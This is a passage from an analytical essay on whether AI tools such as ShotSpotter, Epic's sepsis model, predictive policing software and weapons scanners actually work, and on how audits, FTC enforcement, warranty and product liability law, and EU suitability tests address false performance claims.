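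An unconfirmed alert may still be correct. In June 2023 officers responded to 940 alerts. They confirmed 122 as shootings, judged 47 to be something else, and found no evidence either way for the other 771. The share of alerts that were correct could therefore be anywhere from 13 to 95 percent. The police argued that some shootings are confirmed only after further investigation, but they don't track these later confirmations. Officers spent about 427 hours that month on alerts they couldn't confirm.

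The auditors also tested the claim that ShotSpotter gets officers to shootings sooner. Police arrived 98 seconds faster after an alert than after a 911 call about shots outdoors, whereas public figures had suggested a gain of five minutes. The police replied that the real gain was larger because people often hesitate before calling. Nobody called 911 about 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings, which is probably the best evidence in the system's favour. The auditors had no comparison group, so they could not tell whether the system saved any lives.

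The New York City Comptroller's auditors recommended that the police not renew their ShotSpotter contract without a more thorough evaluation. The police said there was no time for one, although nearly six months remained on the contract. In *SoundThinking Dispatches NYC Comptroller Report's Misleading Assertions on ShotSpotter* (2024), SoundThinking's chief executive and two co-authors pointed to a recent rise in shootings and urged officials to use every tool available. A rise in shootings makes an accurate detector more valuable, but it isn't evidence that ShotSpotter is accurate.

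On February 5, 2025, New York City Comptroller Brad Lander refused to register the ShotSpotter contract renewal because the paperwork broke procurement rules. His office's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025) explains that the office can reject a contract only on procedural grounds, so the audit played no part. Lander overstated the audit's findings when he said that ShotSpotter sends officers to "car backfires and other loud noises" nearly 87 percent of the time, because that figure includes all the alerts for which officers found no evidence either way.

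Thirteen days later, SoundThinking (2025) announced a three-year renewal worth about $21.8 million. It advertised an average accuracy of 94 percent for 2024 and mentioned the contract's 90 percent standard in the same passage. If the company used the contract's formula, the 94 percent figure does not measure false alarms.

### Epic's sepsis alert

At a National Academies workshop, recorded in *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), the criminologist David Weisburd and the economist Jens Ludwig called for an agency like the FDA to test police technology before forces adopt it. But some widely used medical tools have avoided the FDA's review. One, a model from the health records company Epic, had no FDA clearance when hundreds of American hospitals used it to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

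Researchers at the University of Michigan checked Epic's sepsis prediction model against their own hospital's records. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues examined 38,455 hospital stays, 6.6 percent of which involved sepsis. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model had a sensitivity of 33 percent and a specificity of 83 percent.

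Out of 1,000 stays, about 66 would involve sepsis, and the model would flag 22 of them. It would also flag 17 percent of the other 934, or about 159. Of the 181 alerts, 12 percent would be correct. Staff would have to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis, and they would miss two-thirds of the cases if they relied on the alerts.

On a ward where a fifth of patients had sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would make 33 percent of alerts correct, so a hospital can't assume its share of correct alerts will match another hospital's.

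Flagging 18 percent of patients at random would catch 18 percent of sepsis cases. The model caught 33 percent, so it did less than twice as well as chance. Plainfield's robbery forecasts beat chance by more, but a far smaller share of them were correct because robbery in any one box during any one shift is much rarer than sepsis among hospital patients.

Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, while the Michigan researchers found 0.63. (An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.) Epic objected that hospitals should tune the model before using it. Choosing a different threshold, however, only trades missed cases for false alarms and leaves the AUC unchanged.

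In 2022 Epic released a revised version and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data, which goes further than changing a threshold. Results from the original version therefore can't show how well the current one works. Because each hospital ends up with a slightly different model, a single national test of the revised version is impossible, and each hospital has to check its own.

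Later research at Michigan found that the original model's AUC was 0.87 for predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 0.62 for those made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. The model had been picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as the tests they ordered. An evaluator who ignores the timing of alerts can credit a system for telling users what they already know.

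### Police programmes in 2025 and 2026

Police forces are still buying systems without publishing this kind of check. *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech* (Buchanan, December 2026) reported that the city had extended its contract despite little data showing that the technology is effective. SoundThinking moved Geolitica's customers to its own patrol software, ResourceRouter, which it advertises as a way to direct patrols for the greatest impact.

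New York has tried other products since the ShotSpotter audit began. In *How To Deploy AI To Improve Policing in New York* (2026), Alex Chohlas-Wood, a former director of analytics for the city's police, describes a month-long pilot of weapon scanners in the subway. The scanners found 12 knives and no guns, and gave 118 false alarms. They may have missed guns, people with guns may have stayed away, or nobody may have happened to carry one past. Sending officers through with hidden, unloaded guns would have shown whether the scanners could detect them. In 2023 the department also announced a trial of software that reviews body-camera footage, but it had published no results by February 2026.

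Some outside checks should become easier. From 2027, a new law will require New York's police to publish quarterly the date, time and location of gunfire incidents, including those in which nobody is hit, according to Police1's *NYPD to begin releasing data on 'shots fired' incidents* (2026). If the city also released every ShotSpotter alert, anyone could repeat much of the comptroller's work.

Amnesty International reported in February 2025 that about three-quarters of British police forces had used some kind of crime prediction. Its report, *Automated Racism*, concentrated on discrimination. That August, the government announced £4 million for prototypes of a map that would forecast crime across England and Wales. The map is meant to be fully working by 2030. If the government archives each day's map and the patrol records, researchers will be able to check the forecasts. They will also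 need a simple map of past crimes for comparison, which the Plainfield analysis lacked.

### Accuracy without effect

A retrospective check can cover years of use in a few weeks and show that a tool predicts badly, but it can't show what would have happened without the tool. Officers in Plainfield ignored the forecasts, so the software would have had no effect on crime there even if every forecast had been right. Because they ignored the forecasts, the software's accuracy was also easy to measure. When a police force follows its software more closely, there are fewer forecasts that officers haven't acted on, and so fewer to check.

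A police force could hide a random tenth of the forecasts from its officers to measure how accurate the software is when nobody acts on it. Comparing crime in the hidden and visible forecast areas would also give an estimate of how much crime the patrols prevent, although in a city the size of Plainfield it would take many years to record enough crimes.

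## Arguments for keeping the two checks apart, and the record of enforcement against false claims

Nobody required the Plainfield police to test their crime-forecasting software before buying it, and there is a respectable case for leaving that decision to the police. The department was paying, so it had its own reason to ask whether the software was worth the money. New York's lawmakers could defend their audit law in the same way, since employers, unlike rejected applicants, can look after their own interests.

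### The buyer's own interest in a good tool

An employer that buys a bad hiring tool ends up with bad workers, but if the tool rejects more women than men, the women suffer most of the harm. A state that requires only a bias audit therefore addresses the harm that buyers are most likely to neglect. Raji and colleagues partly agree, describing functionality as a safety risk that is "aligned with profit-oriented goals".

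But a tool's ordinary mistakes also harm people who never chose it. RealPage, which screens tenants for landlords, wrongly reported that Davone Jackson had an arrest record. He lost a place in low-income housing and spent nearly a year in a small motel room with his nine-year-old daughter. The landlord could let the home to someone else. Similarly, an employer with ten equally good applicants for one job loses nothing by wrongly rejecting nine of them.

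Some buyers may save money when a tool is wrong. Raji and colleagues mention an automated welfare system in Indiana, built under a $1.4 billion contract, that increased denied applications by 54 percent. The governor stuck with the system. The 54 percent figure doesn't show how many denials were mistaken, but a state saves money on a mistaken denial too, at least until the applicant appeals.

Buyers also can't see many of the failures. Evolv, a Massachusetts company, sells AI weapons scanners to schools, and a school rarely learns that a scanner has missed a knife unless somebody uses it. NBC Chicago reported that a district in Utica, New York, cancelled its contract after a student was stabbed. A Utah district called its scanners an "effective deterrent" and said fewer weapons were coming onto campus, according to KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools*. The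 scanners may well deter people, but schools learn about weapons mainly by finding them, so a scanner that misses weapons could also make it seem that fewer are coming in.

Bad publicity doesn't always deter buyers. Baltimore's schools signed a four-year, $5.46 million deal with Evolv while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating the company's marketing, Government Technology reported. NYU Tandon's *Schools stick with Evolv after FTC action* describes customers as loyal and highly satisfied. They may have good reasons, but a scanner also helps a school reassure parents, and it can do that whether or not it finds weapons.

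Police forces have been slow to give up doubtful tools as well. According to *Politicians Move to Limit Predictive Policing After Years of Controversial Failures* (Thomas, 2024), Los Angeles introduced its LASER programme in 2011 and Chicago began its list of high-risk people in 2012. Both lasted until 2019, by which time city inspectors had begun asking what they achieved.

### Cost and skill

An auditor can calculate a hiring tool's impact ratio from a spreadsheet. Testing whether the tool picks good workers takes job ratings, a statistician and often a year of waiting, and a medical trial can take far longer. A small police department that had to test whether its tools work might ignore the rule or buy nothing. Start-ups might leave the market to larger vendors that can afford trials. The modest check is better if people would not carry out the more demanding one.

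These are good reasons not to demand a randomised trial for every product, but they don't justify an agency acting on results that none of its staff can judge. In 2014 the BBC found that some international students in Britain had got other people to take their English tests. ETS, the company that ran the tests, used voice recognition to look for more cases. Raji and colleagues report that it classified 58 percent of 58,459 tests as "invalid" and another 39 percent as "questionable". The Home Office, which runs Britain's immigration system, began cancelling visas even though it lacked the expertise to check these results and didn't at first consult an expert.

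Experts on the two sides of the dispute later estimated the error rate at 1 to 30 percent. If those rates apply to the tests that ETS called invalid, ETS misclassified between about 340 and 10,000 of them. Of 12,500 people who appealed against immigration decisions, 3,600 won, though only some did so by disproving the accusation. A sample of recordings from people whose identity was certain would have given the Home Office a much better idea of the error rate before it cancelled anyone's visa.

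Many useful tests are fairly cheap. A reporter exposed a fault in an interview tool by reading aloud in German. A vendor can test a product once and give the results to every customer, although each buyer still needs to do some testing with its own data. Riskier uses could require stronger evidence, as Bland suggests for police tools.

### Disagreement about what "works" means

A regulator that decides how to measure whether software works also decides whose goal counts, whereas a bias audit at least comes with a formula. With policing software, for example, a police chief may want fewer burglaries, residents may want fewer pointless stops, and a mayor may want a smaller overtime bill. The software could help with one of these and make another worse.

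The FTC has recently shown how political an official idea of accuracy can become. On July 1, 2026, it proposed a policy statement on what it calls the suppression of accuracy in AI systems (*Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2026). The FTC argues that customers expect truthful and accurate answers, so a company may be deceiving them if it steers its system towards another goal without saying so. President Trump had ordered the FTC to address state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs". The proposal singles out Colorado's AI Act, which it describes as "recently revised", though Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, says the act has already been repealed.

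ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), a law firm's commentary, argues that the proposal is wrong about both how companies build AI systems and what "accurate" means. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* rejects the idea that correcting bias makes a system less accurate. Correcting bias can reduce accuracy, as the hiring example with 70 good workers in one group showed, but replacing a bad measure can improve accuracy and reduce a disparity at once. Comments on the proposal closed on July 31, and no final statement appears to have followed.

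This disagreement is a weak reason to keep the two checks apart, because people disagree about bias too. IntelliVision, a facial recognition company, advertised "zero gender or racial bias", although its software's error rates differed substantially by sex and race. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) supported the FTC's case against the company but declined to define bias as unequal error rates. Ferguson, who now chairs the commission, called that definition "open to philosophical and political dispute". A developer's intentions might matter, for instance, or its efforts to avoid disparities. But IntelliVision had used the word without explaining it, so the company had to be able to support every meaning a reasonable customer might give it.

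The same approach would work for performance. A law could require a vendor to state what its tool does and how it measured success, then have the tool tested against that statement. Vendors would still choose flattering measures, but buyers and rejected applicants could see which ones they chose. If a vendor couldn't say what "culture fit" means, its claim to measure it couldn't be tested, and employers should know that before they buy.

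### Approval for uses that should be refused

Some critics of AI are wary of performance tests for a different reason. If a government certified that a tool could predict who would commit a crime, police forces would cite the certificate whenever anyone objected to punishing people for things they hadn't done. Campaigners who had argued mainly that the tool was inaccurate would have few arguments left.

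A system can also be fair and accurate while serving the wrong objective. In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) describe the model that chose patients for extra care by predicting their costs as "competently predicting the wrong thing". Replacing cost with a closer measure of medical need would have raised the share of Black patients selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. Ragnedda and Ruiu call it "bias laundering" when an institution turns a political choice into a technical target and an auditor then certifies that the system meets it.

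Their remedy is to ask who defined the problem, who controls the system, who gains from it and who bears its errors, and who can contest its decisions. As part of the first question, they want an institution to explain why the proxy it chose represents the real goal and what would happen without automation. A good performance test would include both, so the problem of wrong objectives is a reason to test performance against a better measure rather than skip the test.

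Certification may still make a use that people should reject look respectable. Bias audits already do this, for example when an auditor's dashboard shows green for every result. It makes sense to decide first whether a use is acceptable at all, as the EU did when it banned certain crime predictions about individuals, and then test only the uses that remain. Legislators don't always do this, and opponents of a technology take a risk when they ask for evidence that it works.

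### Laws against false claims

Raji and colleagues list many laws that already apply to products that don't work. They argue that discrimination and due process raise hard questions about how existing law should treat AI, but that a broken AI product looks like any other broken product. They write, "Where AI doesn't work, suddenly regulatory authority is easy to find". They think discrimination claims also become easier, because an employer can't justify a disparity caused by a tool that predicts nothing. The Justice Department's 2026 reading of job-relatedness would considerably weaken the point about discrimination claims. But if their other points are right, a new duty to test performance might be unnecessary.

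The main federal law against false claims is the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and affect their decisions about a product, as Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* explains. Leaving out an important fact can be deceptive. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the seller meant to deceive or that anyone was deceived.

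Sellers also need evidence for a factual claim before they make it. Under a policy the FTC adopted in 1984, the amount of evidence required depends on factors including the type of claim, the consequences if it is false and the cost of getting the evidence. A company that advertises test results must have them. The details are still unsettled for AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), though the evidence will probably have to cover how the company trained and tested its model.

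In effect, this is a duty to test performance, but it applies only to sellers that make a claim.

### Five cases

Evolv told schools that its scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items and cut labour costs by 70 percent compared with metal detectors. In a complaint filed in November 2024, the FTC alleged that the scanners had missed weapons in several schools while flagging laptops, binders and water bottles. In October 2022 they missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. Officials at that school turned up the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50 percent. If that means half of all students set off a false alarm, staff at a school of 1,000 would have to check about 500 students every morning.

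Evolv also advertised a report by a "fully independent" research centre. According to Ferguson's concurring statement on Evolv (2024), the complaint alleged that the company helped design the test, worked with the centre to remove unfavourable findings and sponsored lunches at its conferences. A school that asked for outside evidence before buying would have received this report.

Besides its claim about bias, IntelliVision said its facial recognition software was among the most accurate in the world. NIST, the US standards agency, tests this kind of software, and IntelliVision's wasn't in its top hundred. The company had trained its software on images of about 100,000 people, not the millions it advertised, and had used technology to make variants of those images. The FTC could disprove the accuracy claim fairly easily because NIST had already done the testing, but no agency runs a comparable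 public test of hiring tools.

Workado sold a detector of AI-written text that it advertised as 98 percent accurate. Independent testing found it 53 percent accurate on general-purpose writing, little better than chance. The FTC alleged that the underlying model was built to classify academic writing, although Workado said it had also used blog posts and Wikipedia entries. A detector that works well on students' essays might still be useless to a magazine editor.

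DoNotPay called its chatbot "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC charged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, and had not employed lawyers to check its legal features. The commission didn't need to show how often the advice was wrong, because advertising a substitute for a lawyer without evidence was enough to support the charge.

In the fifth case, the Texas attorney general investigated Pieces Technologies in 2024. The attorney general said at least four large hospitals in the state were sending patient data to Pieces so that its software could summarise patients' condition and treatment for staff. Pieces advertised fewer than one "severe hallucination", a type of serious error, per 100,000. The state found this "likely inaccurate" but seems not to have published a measured rate of its own, and Pieces denies any wrongdoing. The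 claim would be very hard to prove. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in 100,000, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. At five minutes per summary, that would take 25,000 hours.

| Company | Limit on its claims | Other terms | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolv | No misrepresentations about detection, false alarms, speed or labour costs | Certain schools may cancel their contracts | None |
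| IntelliVision | No claims about accuracy, bias or resistance to spoofing without reliable testing | None of note | None |
| Workado | No claims about effectiveness without reliable evidence | Email customers; four yearly reports to the FTC | None |
| DoNotPay | No claim to perform like a real lawyer without evidence | Notify people who subscribed from 2021 to 2023 | $193,000 |
| Pieces | Explain its accuracy figures or have an outside auditor substantiate them | Agreement lasts five years, though Texas can end it sooner | None |

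None of these orders requires the company to make its product work. Workado could comply by deleting the figure from its website and still sell the same detector.

The orders also return little money, partly for legal reasons. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the part of the FTC Act used against Evolv allows orders about future conduct but not refunds. Ferguson thought letting schools cancel was at "the very edge" of the commission's authority, and another commissioner thought it went too far. Cancelling ends only future payments, and only schools that signed between April 2022 and June 2023 qualified. The scanners can also be a small part of the expense. The Utah district pays $280,000 for a four-year lease and $250,000 a year for security staff to run the machines, so the lease is about 22 percent of the four-year cost.

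### The FTC in 2026

The FTC has kept bringing cases over false claims about AI. In August 2026, its orders required Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 for falsely claiming to offer an AI marketing service called "Active Listening" (FTC, 2026). The service was supposed to target advertisements by picking up people's conversations through their devices. It would have seriously invaded people's privacy if it had worked, but the FTC charged the firms with deceiving their own customers, businesses that hoped to use it.

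The commission is also reviewing its older orders under the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which directs it to reconsider any that unduly burden AI innovation. In December 2025 it set aside the first, an order against Rytr, which sells AI writing tools (Inside Privacy, *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*). The commission had accused Rytr of letting users generate false and deceptive content, not of selling a product that failed to work as advertised, so the decision has limited bearing on the other cases. *No More Rytrs Block*, a post by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, counts more reopened orders in 2025 than in any earlier year and warns that "little should be considered safe". The commission doesn't appear to have reopened its orders against Evolv, IntelliVision, Workado or DoNotPay.

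The FTC's proposed statement on AI accuracy would keep the rule against false claims, but sellers could easily avoid it by promising very little. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* explains that wrong answers caused by real technical limits wouldn't break the law on their own, though overstating a system's reliability still could. A hiring vendor could therefore advertise its New York bias audit without saying whether high scorers do the job well, leaving the FTC no accuracy claim to challenge.

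The commission has given up disparate-impact cases but still acts against companies that exaggerate what their AI can do, which is almost the reverse of New York's position.

### How many cases, how late and for whom

Few enforcement cases have concerned whether an AI product did what its seller claimed. In 2024 the FTC announced five actions in a sweep called Operation AI Comply. Three concerned deceptive business opportunities, and of the other two, DoNotPay and Rytr, only DoNotPay was about whether the product worked as claimed. Evolv, IntelliVision, Workado, Cox and the Texas settlement bring the total to six. This list is incomplete, but it is short compared with the hundreds of AI devices the FDA authorises each year, each with some evidence about performance. None of the six cases involved a hiring tool or a crime forecast.

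Enforcement also comes late, because an agency that waits for complaints and then gathers evidence will always act after the sales claims have been made. IntelliVision had been making some of its claims for six years before the FTC acted. According to StateScoop, the FTC began investigating Evolv in October 2023, a year after Evolv's system missed a knife. It acted 13 months later.

The enforcement orders did very little for the people the tools judged. Evolv's order gives rights to school districts, not to students who were stabbed or searched. Workado had to email its customers, but not writers whose work its detector had wrongly labeled as AI-generated. DoNotPay is the exception among the five cases in the table, because its subscribers were also the people bad legal advice would harm. It was also the only company that had to pay. In the other cases, the people judged can benefit indirectly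 if a warning persuades buyers to drop a bad product, though Evolv's customers mostly stayed.

The FTC's power over unfair practices can protect people who bought nothing. In December 2023, the FTC imposed a five-year ban on the pharmacy chain Rite Aid's use of facial recognition for surveillance, alleging that the company had failed to prevent harm to shoppers in hundreds of stores. The case was against the company using the technology, not the seller. To prove a practice unfair, the commission must show that it causes substantial injury that people couldn't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. A case about harm can therefore also depend on whether the technology is useful.

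### Warranties and product liability

A buyer with a useless product can also sue. In the United States, goods usually come with an implied warranty that they are fit for their ordinary purpose. If the seller knows the buyer has a particular purpose in mind and is relying on the seller's judgment, there may be a second warranty that the goods suit that purpose. Raji and colleagues think AI that doesn't work will breach both. But compensation is limited to roughly the value of the sale, courts may not treat an online service as goods, and software contracts commonly disclaim these warranties. Fraud can lead to larger awards, but the buyer has to prove the seller knowingly misled them.

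Product liability is more promising for outsiders, because an injured person can sue over a defective product without having bought or used it. Yet Raji and colleagues reported in 2022 that defective software had never led to a product liability verdict in the United States. Courts had doubted that software is a "product" and had treated purely financial losses as a matter for contract law. Because complex software always has bugs, it is also hard to say how much testing is enough. Raji and colleagues argue that this difficulty matters less when a system can't do its basic job, since some courts accept that failure as evidence of a defect.

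The EU's new Product Liability Directive, due to apply to products sold from December 9, 2026, expressly covers software. It lets people claim compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data. A patient harmed by faulty scan-reading software could claim, but a job applicant rejected by a faulty hiring tool generally couldn't, because the directive doesn't cover the loss of a job.

### The European suitability test

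In Europe, people whom a government system flags can also challenge it in court. When a state interferes with a right such as privacy, courts ask whether the measure is suited to its aim, whether something less intrusive would do, and whether the benefit justifies the intrusion. Because the measure must suit its aim, the check for harm includes whether the system works. For example, the police can't justify collecting everyone's data to catch criminals if the system can't help them do so.

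The EU's Court of Justice applied this test to the screening of air passengers in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022). Airlines must send booking records to national law enforcement units, whose software compares them with databases and set criteria for suspicious travel. In 2018 and 2019, officials found that at least five out of six people flagged by the software were false matches. The court accepted that these errors limited the system's suitability, but didn't find it unsuitable, because the software had identified some passengers who posed a risk and officials had to review each match individually before anyone acted on it.

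One correct match in six isn't necessarily bad for a first screen, and Epic's sepsis alerts did worse in Michigan. But the court didn't require figures on how many dangerous passengers the software missed, or how many it flagged that the police would have caught anyway. It was stricter about machine learning, ruling out self-learning systems that could change the screening criteria without human review, partly because passengers might not be able to find out why they had been flagged.

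Under this approach, a state has to show that an intrusive system contributes something, but not how much. The test also applies mainly to public authorities, so it is of little use to someone rejected by a private employer's software.
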